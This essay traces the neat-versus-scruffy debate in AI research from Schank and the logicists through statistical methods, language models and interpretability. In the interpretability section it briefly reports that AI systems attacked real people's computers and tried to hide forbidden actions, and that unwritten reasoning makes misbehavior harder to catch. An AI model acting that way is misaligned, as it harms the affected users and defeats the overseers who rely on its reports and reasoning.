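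The scruffies had a reason for their position beyond any dislike of mathematics. Abelson had warned that formal tools can narrow the problems researchers consider, and a course in logic could start to have this effect on students. But someone who has never studied logic would also struggle to judge when it would help.

The next year, Bundy (1983) answered Schank's article on the state of AI in *The Nature of AI*. Bundy found four incompatible views of the field in Schank's article and agreed with only one. Schank had described AI as finding out how people think, creating new technology, building programs that learn, and using algorithms to study processes in every field of inquiry.

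Bundy rejected the requirement that programs learn, because it would exclude most existing AI, as Schank had admitted. He thought it made sense only if AI meant building a complete artificial person, which, he joked, would also have to sing and dance.

Bundy reconciled the remaining views by dividing the field into three. Computational psychologists study how people think, and knowledge engineers build useful products. He thought most researchers investigated computational techniques that might produce intelligent behavior, and he called this work "mainstream AI." Like Nilsson, he compared it to applied mathematics. In this analogy, computational psychology corresponds to physics, knowledge engineering to engineering, and computer science to pure mathematics.

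Schank had urged researchers to build complex programs that attempted a whole real task. Bundy replied that they also needed to study individual techniques, compare them and publish their limitations. They could do this partly by "teasing out neat techniques from scruffy programs". He thought another rule-based program was worth publishing if it revealed something mildly surprising about what such rules can do.

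This is close to Abelson's advice to start scruffy and then tidy up. Bundy and Schank disagreed about whether a working program was a result in itself or only the raw material for one, a question that had little to do with logic. Bundy had the better argument, because a later researcher could not easily use SAM's success unless someone identified which parts of the program were responsible for it.

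### "Logic Imperialists"

The sharpest reply to Nilsson's address came from Alex Pentland and Martin Fischler, who worked on computer vision at SRI, Nilsson's own institution. Nilsson had tried to exclude much of vision from AI the year before. *A More Rational View of Logic* appeared directly after the address in AI Magazine. Pentland and Fischler signed themselves "The Loyal Opposition" and accused the "Logic Imperialists" of sending everyone else to work in "the procedure factories". They compared the propositional doctrine to defining physics as the study of nature by means of partial differential equations. Physicists find such equations very useful, but a person can do physics without them.

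They accepted that logic can describe anything that anyone can specify precisely. But Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, are just as general, and nobody concludes that people should reason in Turing machines. A biologist could in principle describe a population of cells by quantum mechanics, but the description would be too complicated to use. This is a good answer to any argument that programs should use logic because logic can express scripts, which is all that Hayes's translation supports.

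Pentland and Fischler's main example was about two backpackers of very different weights who want to divide a load fairly. Dividing it in proportion to body weight would make the heavier person's pack too cumbersome, so the backpackers have to compromise. Pentland and Fischler expressed the problem as a sixth-order polynomial equation in the ratio of the two loads. No formula gives its exact solution, so they argued that a theorem prover given the axioms of algebra would get no answer. A numerical method would succeed by guessing a ratio, measuring the error and using it to improve the guess.

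The example is weaker than they thought. With suitable axioms for real numbers, a theorem prover can prove that the polynomial is negative at one ratio and positive at another, and therefore that a solution lies between them. It can narrow that interval as far as the backpackers like. But the numerical method, not the axioms, determines which ratios to try, so logic can express and check the reasoning without guiding it, as with the restaurant script.

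Nilsson proposed that a logicist could attach the numerical method to a logical term. Pentland and Fischler asked why anyone should then say the program reasons by logic, when the attached procedure does all the reasoning. Nilsson had no easy answer. Attachment allows almost any program to have a logical framework, but the framework may then contribute very little.

Pentland and Fischler, who opposed the logicists but were not allies of Yale, also argued that logic alone cannot supply meaning. A set of formulas written to describe first-year calculus might be identical to one describing the Battle of Waterloo, and only its connection with the world would determine which it was about. This objection applies equally to the Yale programs. SAM, like a theorem prover, had no contact with restaurants, and ATRANS meant a transfer of possession only because Schank and his students used it that way.

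### McDermott's break with logicism

In 1987 the journal *Computational Intelligence* published "A Critique of Pure Reason", Drew McDermott's attack on the logicist position he had once held, with replies from other researchers. Reichgelt (1987) listed McCarthy, Hayes and McDermott among those who had held that position.

Logicists wanted to write down what people know before deciding how a program would use it. This plan is sensible if most reasoning is deduction, because the rules of logic then determine what follows from the knowledge, whatever program uses it. McDermott had come to believe that most reasoning is not deductive. For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is choosing among explanations, none of which the cup logically implies. If McDermott was right, the meaning of the written knowledge did not determine what a program should do with it,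 and researchers had little choice but to start writing programs.

McCarthy agreed that explaining the cup took more than deduction, but insisted that deduction was essential. In notes written in October 1986, before the attack appeared in print, he also pointed out that formal nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old. His group had already produced two solutions to the problem of Fred's death. He called logic "the only game in town" and promised that "We logicists will keep at it". He wrote that the only way to beat them was to find something much better that was not just logic in disguise.

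This challenge was harder to meet than it sounds because, as Birnbaum later pointed out, in a broad enough sense any computational scheme for representing knowledge and reasoning with it is a form of logic. A logicist who used "logic" that broadly could count any successful rival approach as logic.

In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with McDermott's criticisms but thought McDermott had given up too much. Doyle argued that reasoning is an activity in which an agent has to choose which inferences are worth making. Two agents with the same beliefs could be brilliant or useless depending on what they wanted. He therefore interpreted default assumptions, such as that Tweety flies, as preferences about what to assume. But he wanted to keep the logicists' practice of describing knowledge precisely before programming it, and to extend it to preferences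 and plans. This seems the best of the replies, because it separates the value of precise description from the doubtful claim that most thinking is deduction.

The old labels were still in use. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared McDermott to a disillusioned Communist, though he said McDermott had not quite become "more antilogical than the most illogical scruffie".

### Sloman and Bundy on whether intelligence must be messy

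Aaron Sloman and Bundy debated neat and scruffy AI at a conference in 1989. Sloman summarized his side in the 1996 Usenet discussion with Engelson and colleagues. He liked neat theories and wished for neat systems, but he thought there was a neat theory of why working intelligent systems would always be partly scruffy.

Any such system will make mistakes, because it sees only part of a complicated and changing world. It also has to act quickly, so it will store conclusions instead of working them out again. One mistake can therefore produce many false beliefs in different parts of memory, and these are very hard to find. A hundred independent yes-or-no statements have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of true and false, and the time taken by every known method of checking consistency grows exponentially in the worst case. Even when the system finds a contradiction, it may not be able to tell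 which beliefs to withdraw. It will repair what causes trouble and leave the rest, so the mess will grow throughout its life. Sloman suggested half-seriously that this is one reason people are not immortal, since it is easier to start again with a new person.

Bundy was more optimistic about neatness. The argument is compatible with some of that optimism, because it concerns what a system becomes after years of use. A designer could still build the system on clear principles and describe its errors exactly. The argument is a much stronger objection to the idea that a program's beliefs should always be consistent, since that would require something Sloman gave good reason to think impractical.

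### Where the two sides really differed

The two sides agreed on some points they appeared to dispute. Both believed that an intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. Birnbaum, who worked at the institute Schank founded at Northwestern University, gave the logicists much of the credit for making the content of knowledge a subject of study. But he added that Schank and Abelson, Feigenbaum and Newell had made the same point without a special commitment to logic. He also thought the logicists had largely won the argument for storing knowledge declaratively. The logicists could still accept that programs need special procedures, since Nilsson had allowed for them.

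The two sides disagreed about how much of thinking is deduction. Birnbaum complained that logicists either neglected reasoning from examples and from faulty guesses that a thinker later repairs, or tried to turn such reasoning into deduction. Nonmonotonic logic was partly an attempt to do the latter.

The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone can specify what a program knows separately from what it does. Logicists used models to define what a belief means, but an inconsistent set of sentences has no models, so a single contradiction leaves the whole set without a meaning of this kind. Birnbaum preferred to define a belief's meaning by its role in thought, perception and action. He accepted McCarthy's point that a program should be able to use a fact for purposes its designer never foresaw, but he thought knowledge could serve many uses without being independent of all of them. His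 position is reasonable and leaves more room for scripts than McCarthy's did.

The remaining disagreement was about priorities. In his reply to McDermott, Nilsson wrote that AI researchers had no special claim on procedures, which belonged to computer science in general. Birnbaum called this a political proposition rather than a scientific one, because it would exclude memory, emotion and visual perception from AI whenever they did not fit the logical framework. He began his article with a story about a friend who was planning a one-semester introduction to AI for graduate students. The friend had proposed topics such as learning and planning, and was surprised when a colleague said that Herbrand's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, was one of the most important things to teach.

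## What happened to the dispute when systems began to learn from data

By 1991 Schank was running a Northwestern University institute that built educational software. Visitors who saw its programs kept asking him where the AI was. In *Where's the AI?*, Schank (1991) tried to work out what they had expected to find.

### Four ideas of what AI is

Schank thought some visitors were looking for an inference engine, the part of an expert system that applies its rules. Others called a program AI if it did something they hadn't thought a machine could do. Programs rarely kept that status for long, and chess programs and character readers lost it once they worked well. Schank still held that AI meant a machine that learns, and he admitted that by this standard nobody had done any AI yet.

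The remaining view was that AI was a "magic bullet". Knowledge is hard to collect and represent, so people who held this view hoped to avoid that work. They imagined a machine so efficient that it could connect things without explicitly representing anything, and they expected intelligence to emerge from connections nobody had planned. Schank attributed this hope to venture capitalists, strangers who wrote him letters, and "possibly some connectionists", meaning neural network researchers.

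Schank also criticized inference engines, which were fairly simple programs that checked whether a set of rules led to any conclusion. The hard part of an expert system was finding out how experts reasoned and organizing what they knew. But investors wanted a product they could sell 100,000 times, so companies sold "shells", which contained an inference engine and programming tools but no knowledge. The buyer's programmers were supposed to add the rules. Schank thought this was hopeless for complex subjects, because the main difficulty was knowing what to program. Nilsson had argued that MYCIN was in effect a theorem prover, but even if he was right, by Schank's account he had described the least important part of the system.

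Schank also demanded that AI programs scale up. When he arrived at Yale in 1974, a junior colleague had a program that could recognize the spoken numbers from one to ten, apparently by comparing each sound with a stored prototype of each number. Schank decided that this was not AI, because the method was unlikely to work for every word in the language. He also criticized SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's famous program for conversing about toy blocks, which he said worked on 31 examples. Anyone could match 31 sentences to 31 responses in a day, so the examples proved little unless the method would extend to others.

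This is very close to Weizenbaum's old objection to conceptual dependency. Schank now applied it to the whole field, including Yale. He wrote that most AI programs before the 1980s were doctoral theses that worked on a few examples, and that nobody had the job of finishing them.

### The cost of writing knowledge by hand

Schank knew from FRUMP how much work it took to finish a program that relied on hand-written knowledge. Yale built FRUMP in 1978 as a successor to SAM. It made fewer inferences than SAM and looked only for the gist of a story. It covered about fifty domains and succeeded on about 75 per cent of the stories in them. The Defense Department, which had paid for the work, wanted to use the program, so Yale hired people to write more knowledge into it. After a year FRUMP was only slightly more robust.

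Schank's company then built ATRANS, which shared its name with the primitive act and read messages about international bank transfers. Banks used it, but it took about thirty person-years to build, on top of the work on SAM and FRUMP, and much of that time went on details such as the abbreviations of bank names. At the same rate, fifty domains would take 1,500 person-years. Some of the work would carry over from one domain to the next, but Schank did not expect this to make the method practical. In his experience, a program that handled fifty examples was probably more than ten times the size of one that handled five.

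Logic did not remove this work. McCarthy hoped that a program could use one fact for many purposes, which would save some repetition, but somebody still had to write the fact. Circumscription lets a program withdraw its conclusion about Tweety without contradiction, but only after somebody has given it the facts about ostriches.

The choice of camp mattered little in Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to record common sense in machine-readable form. His staff wrote millions of statements in a language based on predicate logic, yet the historian Pamela McCorduck called the project "a determinedly scruffy enterprise". Cyc combined a neat language with scruffy contents, but people still had to write all of it.

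Schank himself got around the problem by representing less. ASK TOM, a system from his institute, stored video of experts talking and indexed it so that users could find a relevant clip. The program did not need a full representation of what the experts said, though people still had to work out the indexing. Schank defended such systems as useful even though they "do not know what they know", which was a large concession from someone who had spent two decades on representing meaning.

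### The "victory of the neats"

Speech recognition did scale up, by a route Schank had not expected. In the 1970s he believed that a recognizer would need a theory of how listeners use their understanding of a situation to predict sounds. The method that came to dominate the field was the hidden Markov model. It treats speech as a sequence of hidden states s, roughly the sounds the speaker intends, each of which produces a measurable signal o. The probability of a whole sequence is

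P(s, o) = ∏ₜ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) P(oₜ | sₜ)

The first factor is the chance that one sound follows another, and the second is the chance that the sound produces the signal the microphone picked up. Researchers estimate both from a large collection of recorded speech. The program then looks for the sequence of sounds that best explains a new recording.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used this example in the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They thought AI as a whole had moved towards rigorous theory and proper experiments, and added in a footnote that some people had called the change "a victory of the neats". A year later, in the second edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck described "a Neat hegemony" in AI.

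"Victory of the neats" is a fair description only in the broad sense of "neat", because the winners were mostly not logicists. Russell and Norvig defined neats as people who want AI theories grounded in mathematical rigor, and by 2003 the mathematics was largely probability and statistics. Probability also handles the Tweety example more simply than circumscription does. A program can assign P(Flies | Bird) = 0.9 and P(Flies | Bird, Ostrich) = 0 without contradiction. Adding the fact that a bird is an ostrich changes the answer because the program then uses the second probability instead of the first. The program can estimate these probabilities from data, so nobody has to list the exceptions. The logicists had lost their central claim about representation, while Schank's demand that programs learn had become ordinary practice.

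The wording of the two editions does not support the claim, made in some accounts of the dispute, that Russell and Norvig later changed their minds. In 2003 they attributed the talk of victory to others, said that both approaches were important, and ended by wondering whether "a new scruffy idea" would disrupt the field's stability. In the fourth edition, which came out in 2020 with a 2021 copyright date, they replaced that question with a tentative answer, suggesting that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies".

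In *Reconsiderations*, a short 2005 article for *AI Magazine*, Nilsson retracted or modified some of the points in his 1983 address. In his 2009 history of the field, he wrote that AI needed both camps while it was still immature. Scruffies were better at exploring beyond established theory, and neats helped to codify what the scruffies found so that others could learn it. Bundy had recommended much the same division of labor in 1983.

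### Scripts learned from newspapers

In 2008 Nathanael Chambers and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford applied statistics to Schank's subject. *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* described a program that learned something like scripts from newspaper text, without anyone specifying what usually happens.

The program follows one person, the protagonist, through each article. It records every verb attached to that person and whether the person is its subject or object. An article about a trial might yield "police arrested X", "X pleaded" and "the jury convicted X". The program then measures how strongly each pair of events goes together:

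pmi(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b share a protagonist. If they do so eight times as often as they would by chance, the fraction is 8 and its logarithm is positive. If they are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and the logarithm is 0. To predict what else happened in a story, the program adds up each candidate event's scores with all the events already known and picks the candidate with the highest total. A separate classifier, trained to recognize which of two events came first, puts the events in a partial order.

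Chambers and Jurafsky tested the program by removing one event from a chain and having it rank the possible replacements. It ranked them 36 per cent better than a baseline that counted verbs appearing together but ignored whether they shared a protagonist. It also improved on the baseline by 25 per cent in a test of putting events in order.

The results were modest, but unlike SAM and FRUMP, the method did not need new programming for each kind of event. Abelson had insisted that each event in a script cause or enable another, while the program required only that events tend to appear together. The test was also easier in one respect than SAM's task with the lasagna story. The missing event in the test was one that a journalist had mentioned, whereas SAM had to supply a meal that the story left out. Such unstated events are harder to learn for a program that counts what writers mention.

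Large language models have since gone far beyond both programs. They can answer questions about John's lasagna, or about a story set almost anywhere else, without a programmer writing a script for restaurants or any other setting.

### Schank on counting words

Schank was unimpressed by statistical AI. In a 2015 IBM commercial, Watson, the company's question-answering system, tells Bob Dylan that the themes of his songs include "time passes" and "love fades". In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, Schank (2015) objected that anyone who remembered the 1960s would call Dylan a protest singer. Dylan's listeners hardly needed to hear the word "anti-war" to understand him, but a program that counted words would miss the point. Schank wrote that counting words was "what data analytics and machine learning are really all about".

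In Schank's second example, someone worries after hearing that a friend is buying a lot of sleeping pills. A person would think of suicide and might hurry over to talk to the friend. Schank thought Watson would do neither. He held that reasoning requires goals, plans, past experiences, and some grasp of what other people believe.

His suspicion of the advertising was reasonable. By February 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* was reporting on IBM's retreat from Watson in health care, and *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021), a blog post, set that report beside Schank's criticism. His general claim about machine learning has held up much less well. Language models now readily connect the sleeping pills with suicide. Developers train them to look out for that danger, so it is not the fairest test, but the models also make ordinary inferences of this kind on subjects nobody prepared them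 for. They learned to do so mainly by predicting words. Schank was right that understanding a sentence takes a great deal of background knowledge, but he underestimated how much of it a program could extract from text.

### Which predictions held up

The idea that Schank had dismissed as a magic bullet came closest to what worked. Nobody explicitly represents restaurants or dentists in a language model, and its designers did not plan most of the connections it makes. But its abilities required enormous quantities of text and computation. Schank was therefore correct in his other answer to his visitors, that the AI was "in the size", by which he meant the size of a machine's knowledge.

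Schank's demand that programs learn has been only partly met. Language models acquire nearly all their knowledge through training, as he wanted, but most stop learning afterward. In 1983 Schank complained that Yale's programs did not recognize a story they had already been given. A language model can recognize a repeated story within one conversation, but without some added form of memory it will not recognize the story in a new conversation the next day.

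McCarthy's prospects looked poor by 2003, but language models do much of what he wanted from the advice taker. A user can tell a model a new fact in English without knowing how it works, and the model will usually draw sensible conclusions and use the fact for purposes the user never mentioned. It does not deduce these conclusions by rules of logic. McCarthy had the right goal but was wrong that only logic could achieve it.

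It is harder to say what this implies about people, the question Schank and Abelson cared about most. Noam Chomsky complained in 2012 that statistical models might be useful but led away from understanding. Norvig, who had already disputed Chomsky's view of such models, held that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, of a good scientific model. That seems right, but the evidence is weak here because a program can learn what happens in restaurants from millions of documents, while a child needs only a few meals out.

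### Neat mathematics and scruffy behavior

Neural networks don't fit either label well. In the 1996 discussion with Engelson and colleagues, Sloman wrote that the revival of neural networks in the 1980s had given the contrast "a strange twist". Researchers designed the networks with neat mathematics, but on any difficult problem the networks' behavior was scruffy and hard to understand.

The description suits a language model well. Its basic training takes two lines to state. The designers choose a measure of error,

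L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network and wₜ is the next word, or piece of a word, in the training text. The error is large when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The training program then changes every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η sets the size of the step, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Nothing in either line mentions restaurants, grammar or birds. Whatever the network knows about them ends up spread over billions of numbers that nobody chose.

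The daily work of building such systems is scruffy too, since much of it is trying things and keeping what helps. A public disagreement in 2017 resembled the one Abelson had described in 1981. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, accepting an award at a leading machine learning conference, compared the field to alchemy because even its engineers understood many of its methods poorly. Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, answered that useful devices usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

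Some researchers hoped to find order in trained networks by taking them apart. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break a network into components that people could understand and to explain how these produced its behavior. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had moved away from this goal and would now favor work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

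The change only weakly supports Sloman, because Lindsey gave practical reasons for it. AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why. Newer models could also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they wrote was becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehavior. A team with such reasons can postpone seeking a complete explanation without concluding that none exists.

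Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks neural networks are much tidier than they look. Researchers had largely given up on studying single neurons because many seemed to do unrelated jobs. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most such cases come from poor tools, flaws in early designs, or a neuron's job growing in understandable steps. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

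In a preliminary audit of one language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles". He estimated that about 90 per cent of these poles had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related ones. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as a single job, and he offers the whole argument as a working hypothesis. Two studies give it some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that he co-wrote, found that short descriptions could capture what neurons do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search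 and usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

Even if Cammarata is right, a "clean" network would not be neat in the sense of the old dispute. His examples include a neuron for the *Titanic* and another for Donald Trump, which also responds, more weakly, to hats with Trump's slogan. A network made of such parts would be legible, but the general principle would be in its training, and the network itself would still hold the vast amount of specific knowledge that the scruffies always said intelligence needed.

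### Logic as a checker

Logic has returned in a narrower role. In 2026 AI systems produced mathematical proofs in a form that a computer could check. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of inference, regardless of how the AI found the steps.

In Pentland and Fischler's backpacker problem, too, a numerical method could find the answer and logic could confirm it. The logicists wanted to use deduction to find answers as well as check them. Logic used for checking still provides the guarantee that researchers had to give up with nonmonotonic reasoning, but only for what people can state exactly. A mathematician can write a theorem as a formal sentence, but nobody has yet written down everything a customer knows about restaurants that way.
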